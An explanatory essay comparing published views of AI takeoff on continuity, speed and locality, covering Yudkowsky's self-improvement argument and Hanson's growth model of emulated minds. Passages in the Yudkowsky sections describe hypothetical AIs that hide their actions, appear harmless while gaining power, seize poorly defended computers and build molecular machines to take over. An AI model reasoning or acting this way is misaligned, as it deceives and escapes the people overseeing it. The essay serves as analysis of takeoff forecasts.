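# How published views of AI takeoff compare on continuity, speed and locality

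## What continuity, speed and locality measure

AI takeoff is the transition from a world where AI does some human work and people remain in charge of nearly everything to one where AI does most of the work, holds most of the power, or both. How the transition goes determines how much opportunity people have to react. A government with twenty years can pass laws, see which ones fail and pass better ones, which it couldn't do in three weeks. Takeoff is distinct from "timelines", the usual word for the date at which advanced AI arrives. Someone can expect a short or a long transition whether they think it will come early or late.

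Much of the published disagreement goes back to an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the forecaster Tom Davidson later added their own definitions. Readers tend to label all five views "fast" or "slow", which loses most of their content because the labels combine three separate questions. Continuity concerns whether progress jumps ahead of its trend, speed concerns how long the transition takes, and locality concerns whether it happens inside one project or across the whole world.

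### How "slow" came to mean two things

Raemon's *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, is about the confusion over the word "slow". Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, but Christiano, who popularised the phrase, used it for a smooth takeoff. Christiano also happened to expect advanced AI fairly late, which made the two readings easy to confuse.

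An invented example shows the difference between continuity and speed. Suppose human-level AI takes 20 units of research, and people working unaided complete one unit a year. In a smooth world, early AI tools begin to help after year 5. They double the pace for five years, then raise it to five units a year, and human-level AI arrives at the end of year 11. In a sharp world, the tools are useless until the last unit of research is complete, so human-level AI arrives at year 20 and everything changes within weeks. The smooth world is conventionally called "slow" and the sharp world "fast", although human-level AI arrives nine years sooner in the smooth world. The labels do fit the length of the transition, which lasts six years in the smooth world and weeks in the sharp one.

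Raemon weakly expects smooth takeoffs to come sooner on average because, as in the example, AI helps make more AI throughout. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, makes the same point with graphs in which the "slow" curve is higher than the "fast" one throughout when the two are overlaid. Both arguments hold the difficulty of the problem fixed. Someone who thinks every increment of capability is hard to achieve can consistently expect a takeoff that is both gradual and far off.

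One commenter on Raemon's post saw nothing odd in the old usage, since they took "fast" to describe the slope of the curve. That reading is reasonable, but people who read the word differently have no way of noticing the difference. Raemon suggests saying "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. This would help somewhat, though a pair of opposites still doesn't specify a number. In the AI safety textbook chapter *Takeoff*, a slow takeoff lasts "months or years". Bostrom calls that range moderate and uses "slow" for decades or centuries.

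*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects the meanings of AI takeoff then in use. Barnett wrote it after repeatedly asking people what they meant by "fast" or "slow" and getting answers he hadn't expected. He defines takeoff loosely, as the dynamics of the world around the development of powerful AI, and lists more than a dozen versions, most of which address different questions.

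| Entry in Barnett's list | What it describes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, or "foom" | One system quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it | Locality and speed |
| Hanson's "slow" takeoff | No project gets far ahead, though the economy may double in months | Locality |
| Bostrom's slow, moderate and fast | Clock time from human level to superintelligence | Speed |
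| Continuous takeoff | Powerful AI arrives roughly where past trends put it | Continuity |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one | Continuity and speed of output |
| Soft takeoff by economic share | AI's share of economic activity rises slowly | Speed |
| Individual or collective takeoff | One system gains, or many do | Locality |
| Drexler's AI services | Many specialised systems improve together, with no single one in the lead | Locality |
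| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Capability follows smooth exponential curves | Continuity |
| Event horizon | Past some point, models of the future stop working | Continuity, denied |
| No takeoff | Economic growth never becomes very high, perhaps never above 30% in a year | Whether there is a takeoff at all |

Hanson's row shows that the old labels can be very misleading. People called his view slow because he rejected Yudkowsky's, but he described an economy that doubles in months, which would be faster growth than any in history.

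### Continuity: years of progress in one step

A takeoff is continuous on a given measure to the extent that progress matches what past progress would predict. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts quantified this. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) measures a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. If a test score has risen 10 points a year and a new system adds 50 points overnight, that is a five-year jump.

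AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the full procedure. The researchers calculate the average rate of progress up to the last data point, convert the new advance into years at that rate, and subtract the years that have passed since that point. In their example, a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. They report discontinuities of at least ten years and count those of at least a hundred as large. Because of the subtraction, a metric that stalls for a century and then gains exactly a century's worth of progress at once scores zero.

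The measure doesn't work for first appearances, because the count of any new product goes from zero to one on a single day, which is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets these cases aside as common and uninteresting. AGI may itself be a first appearance, but AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would also move some broader metric with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, where one can look for a jump.

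Every score depends on two judgments, which metric to use and what shape the past trend had. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about seven thousand years of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but, on admittedly weak evidence, not clearly an advance in cost-effectiveness. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship size to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, if one fits a curve that was already steepening. AI Impacts' researchers judge the shape of each trend, treating it as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They separately label a jump "robust" if it departs from a well-established trend.

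On the first of these judgments, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* relays Yudkowsky's objection that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once one knows which metric to graph, without having looked gradual beforehand. A forecast of continuity is therefore much more informative if the metric is specified in advance. Barnett raises a related difficulty about the trend. Extrapolating the progress of 1700 to 1800 would have given a badly wrong forecast for the following century, and whether the industrial revolution was a break or a continuation depends on how far back one starts and what pattern one sees.

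These senses of continuity differ from the mathematical one. A function is continuous, roughly, if it has no gaps, and Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that such a function can model even the hardest takeoff. Suppose a capability that used to double every year rises a thousandfold over a weekend, passing through every value in between. The curve is mathematically continuous, but Grace's measure gives a jump of about ten years, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Alexander compares steep but gap-free progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than its neighbour.

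Continuous progress can also be fast. Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) uses the example of generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images. They went from poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, yet each paper added only small improvements and more computing power, and no single project leapt far ahead of the last. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same point. It quotes Christiano's expectation that years will separate very powerful from incredibly powerful AI, then comments that the path would still count as continuous if the gap were rather short.

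### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The Great Eastern's two scores differ so much because they assume two kinds of growth, and the same two kinds run through the whole takeoff literature. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it. Here are both, starting at level 1 with a first doubling of eight years:

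| Level | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: year reached | Length of the latest hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 years |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 years |
| 8 | 24 | 14 | 2 years |
| 16 | 32 | 15 | 1 year |
| 32 | 40 | 15.5 | 6 months |
| 64 | 48 | 15.75 | 3 months |

The hyperbolic column is the curve 16/(16 − *t*), where *t* is the year, and it goes to infinity at year 16. The exponential grows at a fixed rate of about 9% a year, but the hyperbola's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the level already reached. A feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research can produce this pattern. No real quantity reaches infinity, so actual growth of this kind must slow at some point as energy, chips or something else runs short.

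Someone who watches the hyperbola up to year 8 sees one doubling in eight years and may well project an exponential. The hyperbola reaches level 8 at year 14, but that projection doesn't reach it until year 24. By AI Impacts' method, this is a ten-year discontinuity, exactly at the reporting threshold, even though the curve is smooth. An observer who had guessed the hyperbola would measure no discontinuity. This is why people can agree about an intelligence explosion, in which each round of AI-made progress comes faster than the last, and still argue over whether it is "discontinuous". AI Impacts says that an intelligence explosion is not strictly discontinuous, because each step is only a little faster than the one before, but that a sufficiently quick one would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

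*Takeoff* associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with hyperbolic growth. That seems wrong as a general rule, because the shape of a curve shows whether growth is speeding up, but not how fast it is without the doubling time. An exponential that doubles every week grows a thousandfold in ten weeks, while the hyperbola above takes almost sixteen years to grow as much.

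### Speed: a duration or a doubling time

Speed is commonly measured by duration, the time between two stated points, or by doubling time, the time the chosen quantity takes to double. A forecast can seem slow by one measure and fast by the other. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. A summary that gives only the duration or only the doubling time misreports his view.

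### Locality: the leader's share

Locality is how far the gain is concentrated in one project. The simplest measure is the leader's share of the world's AI capability or output at a given moment. A leader with more than half outweighs all the others combined. A lead large enough for its holder to dominate the rest of the world is called a decisive strategic advantage. Such a lead may require a share much larger than half, or much smaller if the rest are divided.

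The locality score also depends on the unit being counted, such as a company or a country. If a hundred American firms each hold 1% of the world's AI capability, locality is very low by company and total by country. *Takeoff* treats the similarity of AI systems to one another as a separate factor. This distinction is useful because a thousand companies might all run copies of the same model, which would spread both the gains and any flaw in the model widely. Systems can also come into conflict when locality is low. One commenter on Barnett's list distinguishes a takeoff in which many systems advance without getting in one another's way from one in which they actively compete, and considers the competitive kind the most worrying of all.

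### What to fix before scoring anything

A score on any of the three axes is meaningless until one has fixed the quantity, the start and end points, and the clock.

The main candidates for the quantity being measured are the design of AI systems, their capability, the economic output they add, and their power to act against opposition. These can change at very different rates. For example, a laboratory might discover a much better training method in a single week, and the models it trains with that method might improve on tests over the next six months. Businesses might take ten years to reorganise around the models, while the law keeps the models away from weapons and bank accounts throughout. Takeoff would last a week in design, six months in capability and a decade in economic output, and there would be no takeoff in power to act against opposition.

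Authors also choose different start and end points. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly beyond human ability. Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, suggests measuring the time AI takes to go from 10% to 90% of world economic activity.

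Baumann chose economic share because he distrusts "human level" as a marker. Machines have different strengths from people, so by the time an AI matches humans at what they do best, it will be far ahead at nearly everything else. He would therefore put human-level AI at the end of the transition, whereas Bostrom puts it at the beginning. On that reading, a takeoff that lasts two days by Bostrom's measure could follow one that lasts fifteen years by Baumann's, in the same world, without the two disagreeing about any event. But economic share lags behind AI's abilities wherever firms or regulators hold AI back. A licensing regime could leave AI at 12% of the economy long after it had passed Davidson's end point, which depends on what AI can do. Baumann suggests in a footnote that in such cases one could count the economic activity that AI could take over if people deployed it.

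Calendar time is the obvious measure of how long a takeoff lasts, and Baumann offers two alternatives. Economic time measures growth. If the world economy normally doubles roughly every 20 years, one year of economic time is growth of about 3.5%, and 40 years is a fourfold expansion, however long it takes. Political time measures change in the relative power of people, institutions and values. If the economy doubles three times during a three-year takeoff, the takeoff lasts three years in calendar time and 60 years in economic time. Baumann finds it plausible that the actual takeoff will be fast in calendar time but much slower in economic and political time. Calendar time is the workable default because economic time stops making sense when growth is zero or negative, and political time has no agreed unit. The alternatives still capture a real difference between three years in which everybody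 has powerful tools and three years today.

### The three axes are independent

Any score on one axis can go with any score on the others. Suppose an index of AI capability has doubled every week for three months, continues at that rate, and goes from the start point to the end point in six weeks. That takeoff is perfectly continuous and extremely fast. Now suppose a new algorithm raises the index by thirty years of past progress in one day, after which progress returns to its earlier slow rate and takes another forty years to reach the end point. That takeoff is slow despite the large jump. Locality can vary independently too. If world output doubles every year for six years, the hundred largest firms might keep their initial shares throughout, or one firm's share might climb from 1% to 80%, and a chart of world output would look the same in both cases.

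Barnett mixes continuity with locality. He defines a continuous takeoff as a trajectory roughly in line with past progress, then explains it as one in which no single project pulls far ahead. But a breakthrough published for everyone to use would advance every project at once, so progress would jump without any one project taking the lead.

The axes are independent in principle but may influence one another in practice, and how much they do is disputed. AI Impacts says that for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity. Barnett disagrees and cites the rifle, which improved a little each decade but still gave the nations able to manufacture it a large strategic advantage over those that weren't. Simple arithmetic supports him. If a leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as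 capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, without any discontinuity. But this assumes that the lead stays at six months when everything else speeds up. A rival that can copy the leader's work in two weeks is never far behind, so the answer depends on how quickly knowledge leaks.

### The scoring sheet

Comparing two authors' views requires the same entries for both. The continuity bands are AI Impacts' own and come from records that often span centuries, so for AI metrics with only a few years of history, the number of years is more informative than the band. Where an author gives no answer, the entry is "not stated" rather than a guess based on the author's reputation as "fast" or "slow".

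| Entry | What to record | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What is taking off | Design, capability, economic output, power to act |
| Start and end points | The two thresholds, in the author's own terms | For example, 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| Clock | The kind of time | Calendar, economic or political |
| Continuity | The largest single advance, in years of past progress, and the assumed shape of the trend | No substantial jump (under 10 years), moderate jump (10 to 100), large jump (100 or more) |
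| Speed | Time between the two points, and the doubling time if the author gives one | Days, weeks, months, years, decades |
| Locality | The leader's share at the end point, and who counts as one leader | One project outweighs the rest, a few share the lead, spread across the economy |

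## Yudkowsky: one system pulls far ahead in a short time

Yudkowsky thinks the first AI that can keep improving itself will probably outgrow everyone else, including rival AIs, before people can respond. He argued this against Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He argued it most carefully in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He defended the view again in online discussions with Christiano in 2021, though by then his argument no longer relied on self-improvement alone.

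### What an AI invests and what it gets back

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor. Yudkowsky restates this as a question about investment. An AI uses its computing power, speed and algorithms to think, and it can use some of that thinking to get more computing power, run faster or improve its algorithms. The improved system then does the same. His question is whether the gain from one round is enough to produce a gain at least as large in the next. He calls these gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

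Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a man who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 every year and believes he is benefiting from compound interest. After fifty years he still has $10,000. If he had reinvested each payment at the same 5%, he would have about $115,000. Yudkowsky thinks people have always been like this man with respect to their own brains. Farming, science and computers made them far more productive, but they couldn't use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

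The comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* express the difference in two equations. Ordinary progress is *y* = *F*(*t*), where the level *y* depends on how long researchers of constant ability have been working. With recursion this becomes d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*), so the current level determines how fast it grows. The second equation doesn't guarantee an explosion. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions a computer can run, can process its own source code and come out faster, but a second pass produces the same compiler, so the improvement stops after one round. One commenter replies that it is an open question which AIs, if any, would follow the second equation. The objection is fair, because the equation describes an explosion but gives no reason to expect one.

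Yudkowsky uses a simple example about computer chips to argue that progress ought to be faster than the old trend once researchers benefit from their own results. Suppose computer speeds double every 18 months when human researchers do the work. If the researchers ran on the computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that nine, then four and a half, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. This is the hyperbola in the table of growth curves above. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the example as a forecast, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

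When Yudkowsky put a version of this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers got better. Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case. A mind running a million times faster than a human would live through a year in 31 seconds, and through the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. It would be strange if such minds still needed 18 months to design the next chip. The example shows that a trend in calendar time depends on who is doing the research. It is weaker evidence about how much faster the chips would arrive, because faster thinking doesn't by itself speed up factories and experiments. This is why his scenario starts with better software and with hardware the AI can rent or steal, which don't require a new factory.

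### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's usual model for the loop is a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In 2021 he compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001 to show how much can depend on a small difference:

| Rounds | Neutrons left at *k* = 0.999 | Neutrons left at *k* = 1.001 |
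|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

The two factors differ by 0.2%, yet one reaction dies out and the other grows until something stops it. If self-improvement works like this, an AI slightly too weak to sustain the loop may look unremarkable, and a slightly better one may transform the world.

The table also shows that just above the threshold, at a factor of 1.001, a doubling takes almost 700 rounds. How long that is in calendar time depends on the length of a round, which *k* does not measure. The physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining pile in Chicago in 1942 at a factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that it was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. At the same factor without the late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So his hard takeoff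 needs both a factor well above 1 and short rounds. An AI that rewrites its own code might complete a round in hours, whereas one that has to wait for a chip factory would need years.

Given a steady supply of outside neutrons, a pile below the threshold settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times that supply, which is ten times at *k* = 0.9 and a thousand times at 0.999. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little, they saw the neutron count rise and then level off. The equivalent for AI would be human researchers who get more and more out of each hour of their own work as their AI tools improve. The chain reaction therefore implies an explosion without warning only if *k* goes from well below 1 to well above it in one step, or in steps too quick for people to notice. Yudkowsky thinks a single basic breakthrough could do this, although he also describes slower routes, such as someone spending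 far more computing power than before on algorithms that already work.

### Why he expects the loop to grow

Yudkowsky describes what would happen at different values of *k*. If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles out. For example, if the return on an investment is only its logarithm, a million units of work return about 14, and adding those 14 to the next investment raises its return by about a ten-thousandth of a percent. Companies could build artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve little more than one, so few companies would make them. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI joins the world economy and speeds it up gradually, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If *k* is far above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an explosion.

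Yudkowsky bases his estimate partly on human evolution, in which he sees no sign of diminishing returns to intelligence. He also thinks human minds are far from the best possible design, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Software can also improve a great deal without better hardware. The chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with 2.4 billion.

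Some of his own evidence points the other way. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, and he suspects that many sciences now need exponentially growing effort to make the same progress each year. He concludes that no single growth law covers all these cases, and that researchers should build causal models that explain them together. He leaves this problem open, so his high value for *k* is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

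Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement is unlikely to stay at a rate between a fizzle and an explosion. A wiki summary of a December 2008 post, reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, says that a process capable of significant progress should either flatline or explode when turned on itself, and that progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky later reasoned that a mind steadily getting better at self-improvement is moving towards the region where self-improvement is fast. This holds only if the remaining problems don't get harder as quickly as the mind gets better. He thinks it would be an odd coincidence if they became much harder just as AI reached human level.

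Yudkowsky gives a very wide range for how capable an AI must be before the self-improvement loop takes off. A compiler that optimises itself falls far short. A von Neumann running fast and in many copies should be enough, because if he couldn't build something better than himself, human researchers couldn't either. Yudkowsky's median is somewhere between the two, so an explosion could start with an AI that is excellent at programming but still poor at persuading people.

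Yudkowsky is equally uncertain about how long it would take to get from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence. It might take years, months, days or seconds. Some AIs might need centuries, but he considers those irrelevant because a faster project would overtake them.

In his 2013 scenario, the AI then learns to predict the structure of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted many protein structures very accurately without being generally intelligent, and by 2021 Yudkowsky said it hadn't much affected the world. One of the scenario's milestones was therefore reachable without the rest, but this doesn't refute the scenario, which also requires designing new machines.

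### Continuous designs, discontinuous effects

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will exist first and will already have large effects. Yudkowsky is sure that people will be able to find close precursors of whatever AI changes the world, just as Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical. But he rejects the claim that these precursors will already have large effects, because he thinks one with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed.

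Yudkowsky argues that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability. His example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which he says added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overstates such breaks, and that they are to be expected when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. A small change in ability can also produce a large change in effect. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of its actions has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them, and then to act.

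In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, it transforms society.

Yudkowsky therefore doesn't expect economic statistics to give much warning. In 2021 he thought it most likely that world output would keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. One reason is that regulation limits what useful but imperfect AI can add to the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes months, and self-driving cars might work years before governments allow them on the road. He thinks an AI that could get past such barriers could also take over. Alexander's summary adds a second reason, which is that an AI might deceive people.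 If its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best strategy may be to appear harmless for a year.

This forecast is difficult to test in advance, because growth would look normal before a sudden takeoff and also if no takeoff were coming. Christiano repeatedly pressed Yudkowsky on this. Yudkowsky conceded that 10% growth in a year, clearly caused by AI spreading through the economy, would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own, but said his model didn't rule it out.

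When also asked, in effect, how long AI would take to go from mediocre to great at improving itself, he suggested a month, or possibly an hour, and said the difference hardly mattered given how developers currently work. The two differ in speed by a factor of about 700, but he is indifferent because he doesn't think anyone would manage to make the AI safe in either period.

### Why one project might leave the rest behind

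An intelligence explosion could still involve thousands of AI projects growing together. Yudkowsky approaches this by asking why the country that knows most doesn't generally pull further and further ahead, given that knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His explanation is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, because practically no genes passed between the two.

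Whether AI projects would resemble countries or species depends on how easily improvements pass between them. Yudkowsky describes two extremes:

| Condition | Local explosion | Global explosion |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade code and learned skills |
| Research results | Leaders keep them secret | Developers sell or publish them |
| Number of projects | Few | Many |
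| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own work on itself | The rest of the AI economy |
| Very large AIs | Act as one system | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Powerful new technologies | Arrive in a rush and multiply the lead | Arrive gradually in many places |

These conditions need not all hold together, and he thinks that high enough returns would outweigh all the others. If a simple trick turned an AI into a superintelligence in five seconds, no rival would be likely to find the same trick in that time, and the AI would gain more by using it than by selling it. He calls this example too extreme to be plausible, but the logic also applies to slower growth. As with the six-month lead in the previous section, a head start is worth more the faster capability doubles, provided that rivals can't copy the work sooner.

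In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that let one competitor get far ahead, and Yudkowsky added some of his own in a comment that he and Hanson reprint. One was the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, built tools to help his team build better tools. Yudkowsky thought differences in this speed helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Another factor was exclusivity. Several projects can use the same design at once, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep others from using them.

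Yudkowsky leans towards a local explosion, mainly because he expects high returns and to a lesser extent because the AI designs of 2013 were so varied and incompatible. But Hanson's arguments, and the example of open-source chess programs that improved faster by sharing their advances, persuaded him that a global explosion was "not completely unthinkable". He also thinks the two outcomes might be balanced closely enough for policy to decide between them.

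Even a global explosion might leave people out. AIs could trade improvements with one another, but nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. Yudkowsky compares humanity to a country whose laws keep out foreign investment, which can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbours grow rich.

In 2021 Yudkowsky's case for locality relied more on how inventions happen. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear pile were unusual prototypes at the edge of much larger fields, and he thought the decisive AI might be too. One project could then spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He allowed that the right approach might instead come from the middle of a crowded, well-funded field. This argument for a large lead would then fail, though he still expected everyone to die.

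### Takeoff without self-improvement

By 2021, Yudkowsky thought an AI might pull ahead in several ways, including by passing the point where *k* exceeds 1. It might also be the first system to acquire truly general intelligence, or the first whose general intelligence keeps growing when its developers add computing power. He imagined a team that assembles the components of a human-like mind and then runs it on a hundred times as many chips, with some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster. That system could become overwhelmingly powerful before it had redesigned anything.

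This makes his conclusion harder to refute. Evidence that returns on AI research are too low to sustain a feedback loop would count strongly against the 2013 argument, but much less against the 2021 one. A critic of the 2021 argument would have to show that generality arrives in small steps, each with effects large enough for people to notice and respond to.

### Yudkowsky's scores

Yudkowsky doesn't say how many years of past progress the jump would equal, but his mainline scenario implies a figure for output if whatever the AI builds counts as production. At 5% growth a year, output takes about 140 years to grow a thousandfold, so an AI that increased production that much within days would be a large jump by AI Impacts' standard.

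| Entry | Yudkowsky's position |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Mainly capability and the power to act against opposition |
| Start and end points | From sustained self-improvement to superintelligence (2013) |
| Clock | Calendar time |
| Continuity of design | Close precursors exist; no figure stated |
| Continuity of effect | Large jump, with world output on trend until the end |
| Speed | Seconds to years (2013); an hour to a month from mediocre to great self-improvement (2021) |
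| Locality | One project outweighs the rest, as the likelier outcome |

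## Hanson: a fast-growing world economy of emulated minds

Hanson agrees with Yudkowsky that advanced AI will probably change the world faster than anything before it. But while Yudkowsky expects one system to outgrow everybody else, Hanson expects the whole world economy to speed up together, as many firms buy, sell and copy one another's advances. For many years his main candidate for the cause was the whole brain emulation, or "em", a software copy of a particular person's brain detailed enough to do that person's job.

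### Growth modes and the next doubling time

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found three long periods of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. He compares the first of them with the growth of the largest animal brains. These figures come from his revision of May 2000:

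| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

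The last column assumes that the next speed-up will resemble an earlier one. For example, dividing 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by farming's speed-up of 246 gives 1.3 weeks. The industrial row looks odd because industry began long before 2020 and the economy has actually been doubling about every fifteen years. In Hanson's fit, the industrial revolution is a very slow transition that is only half complete in 2020, so growth hasn't yet reached its full industrial rate.

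The three projections agree closely, but they all depend on this one way of fitting the data. Hanson also tried adding four exponentials together, which splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps. This version had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the one he prefers, but it allows the next doubling time to be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, from the same period, cites an even earlier version of the projection, whose median forecast was a doubling time of one to two years, starting around 2025. That date has passed without any such change. I therefore put much more weight on the claim that a much faster mode is possible than on the figure of two weeks.

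The data are also very sparse. Most people lived near subsistence until recently, so economic historians infer early output from population. Only two of Hanson's 54 data points are older than 10,000 BC, and the whole hunting mode depends on them.

Hanson tested his method by fitting it to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. That version got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right but put the midpoint of the transition forty years too late. Hanson concludes that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. His dates for the next transition vary a lot. If industry lasts for as much growth as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, while other ways of counting give dates between 2067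 and 2120.

### Why copied minds would speed up growth

Hanson uses a standard model of economic growth to explain what would cause another speed-up, which the historical pattern doesn't show. Firms can build factories and computers quickly, but the supply of human workers grows only as fast as the population. If a machine can do everything a worker does, a firm that needs another worker can buy more hardware and run another copy. The labour supply then grows as fast as people can build computers.

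The model needs only a few quantities. Let α be the weight of labour in production, β the weight of ordinary capital such as factories, and γ the weight of computers. General technology improves at rate *a*, the population grows at rate *n*, and computer prices fall at rate *c*. As long as people do the work, output grows at this rate:

(*a* + α*n* + γ*c*) / (1 − β − γ)

When machines can replace workers, labour's weight moves from the slowly growing population to the rapidly cheapening computers, and the growth rate becomes:

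(*a* + (α + γ)*c*) / (1 − β − α − γ)

The numerator rises because *c* is much larger than *n*. The denominator falls because the economy can now produce labour, so more of each year's output can go into producing the next year's.

Hanson's example sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *c* about 35%. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year and the second gives 45%. He varies the assumptions to see how much the result changes:

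| Assumption | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| People do all the work that needs intelligence | 16 years |
| Machines can do all of it | 18 months |
| Jobs that only people can do keep a fifth of labour's weight | 27 months |
| Machines can do all of it, and all three weights are 20% larger | Under 6 months |

The third row covers services that customers want a person to provide, perhaps for status. Such jobs slow growth a little but don't prevent the speed-up. In the last row, Hanson also lowers the rate of general technological progress so that growth before the transition stays about the same, but the doubling time afterwards is less than a third as long.

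These calculations assume that technology improves at a fixed rate however large the economy becomes. Hanson calls this conservative, and also tries a version where producers learn by doing, so that technology improves with accumulated production. In this version, transferring less than 4% of labour's weight to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If slightly more is transferred, there is no steady growth rate and growth keeps accelerating. His preference for steady growth modes over an explosion therefore depends partly on which version of the model he uses.

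The transition could also be fairly quick. In one example, computers go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. This requires the human advantage over computers to be three times as large in the harder jobs as in the easier ones, and output per person to grow by 22% a year over those years. Wages eventually fall with the price of computers, but people's total income can still rise if they keep their share of the capital.

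Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies this reasoning to a society of emulated people, or ems. He later summarised its forecast as an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Ems suit the argument well because copying a brain doesn't require understanding how intelligence works. The growth model, however, requires only machines that can replace workers, so it would apply equally to AI that doesn't resemble a brain.

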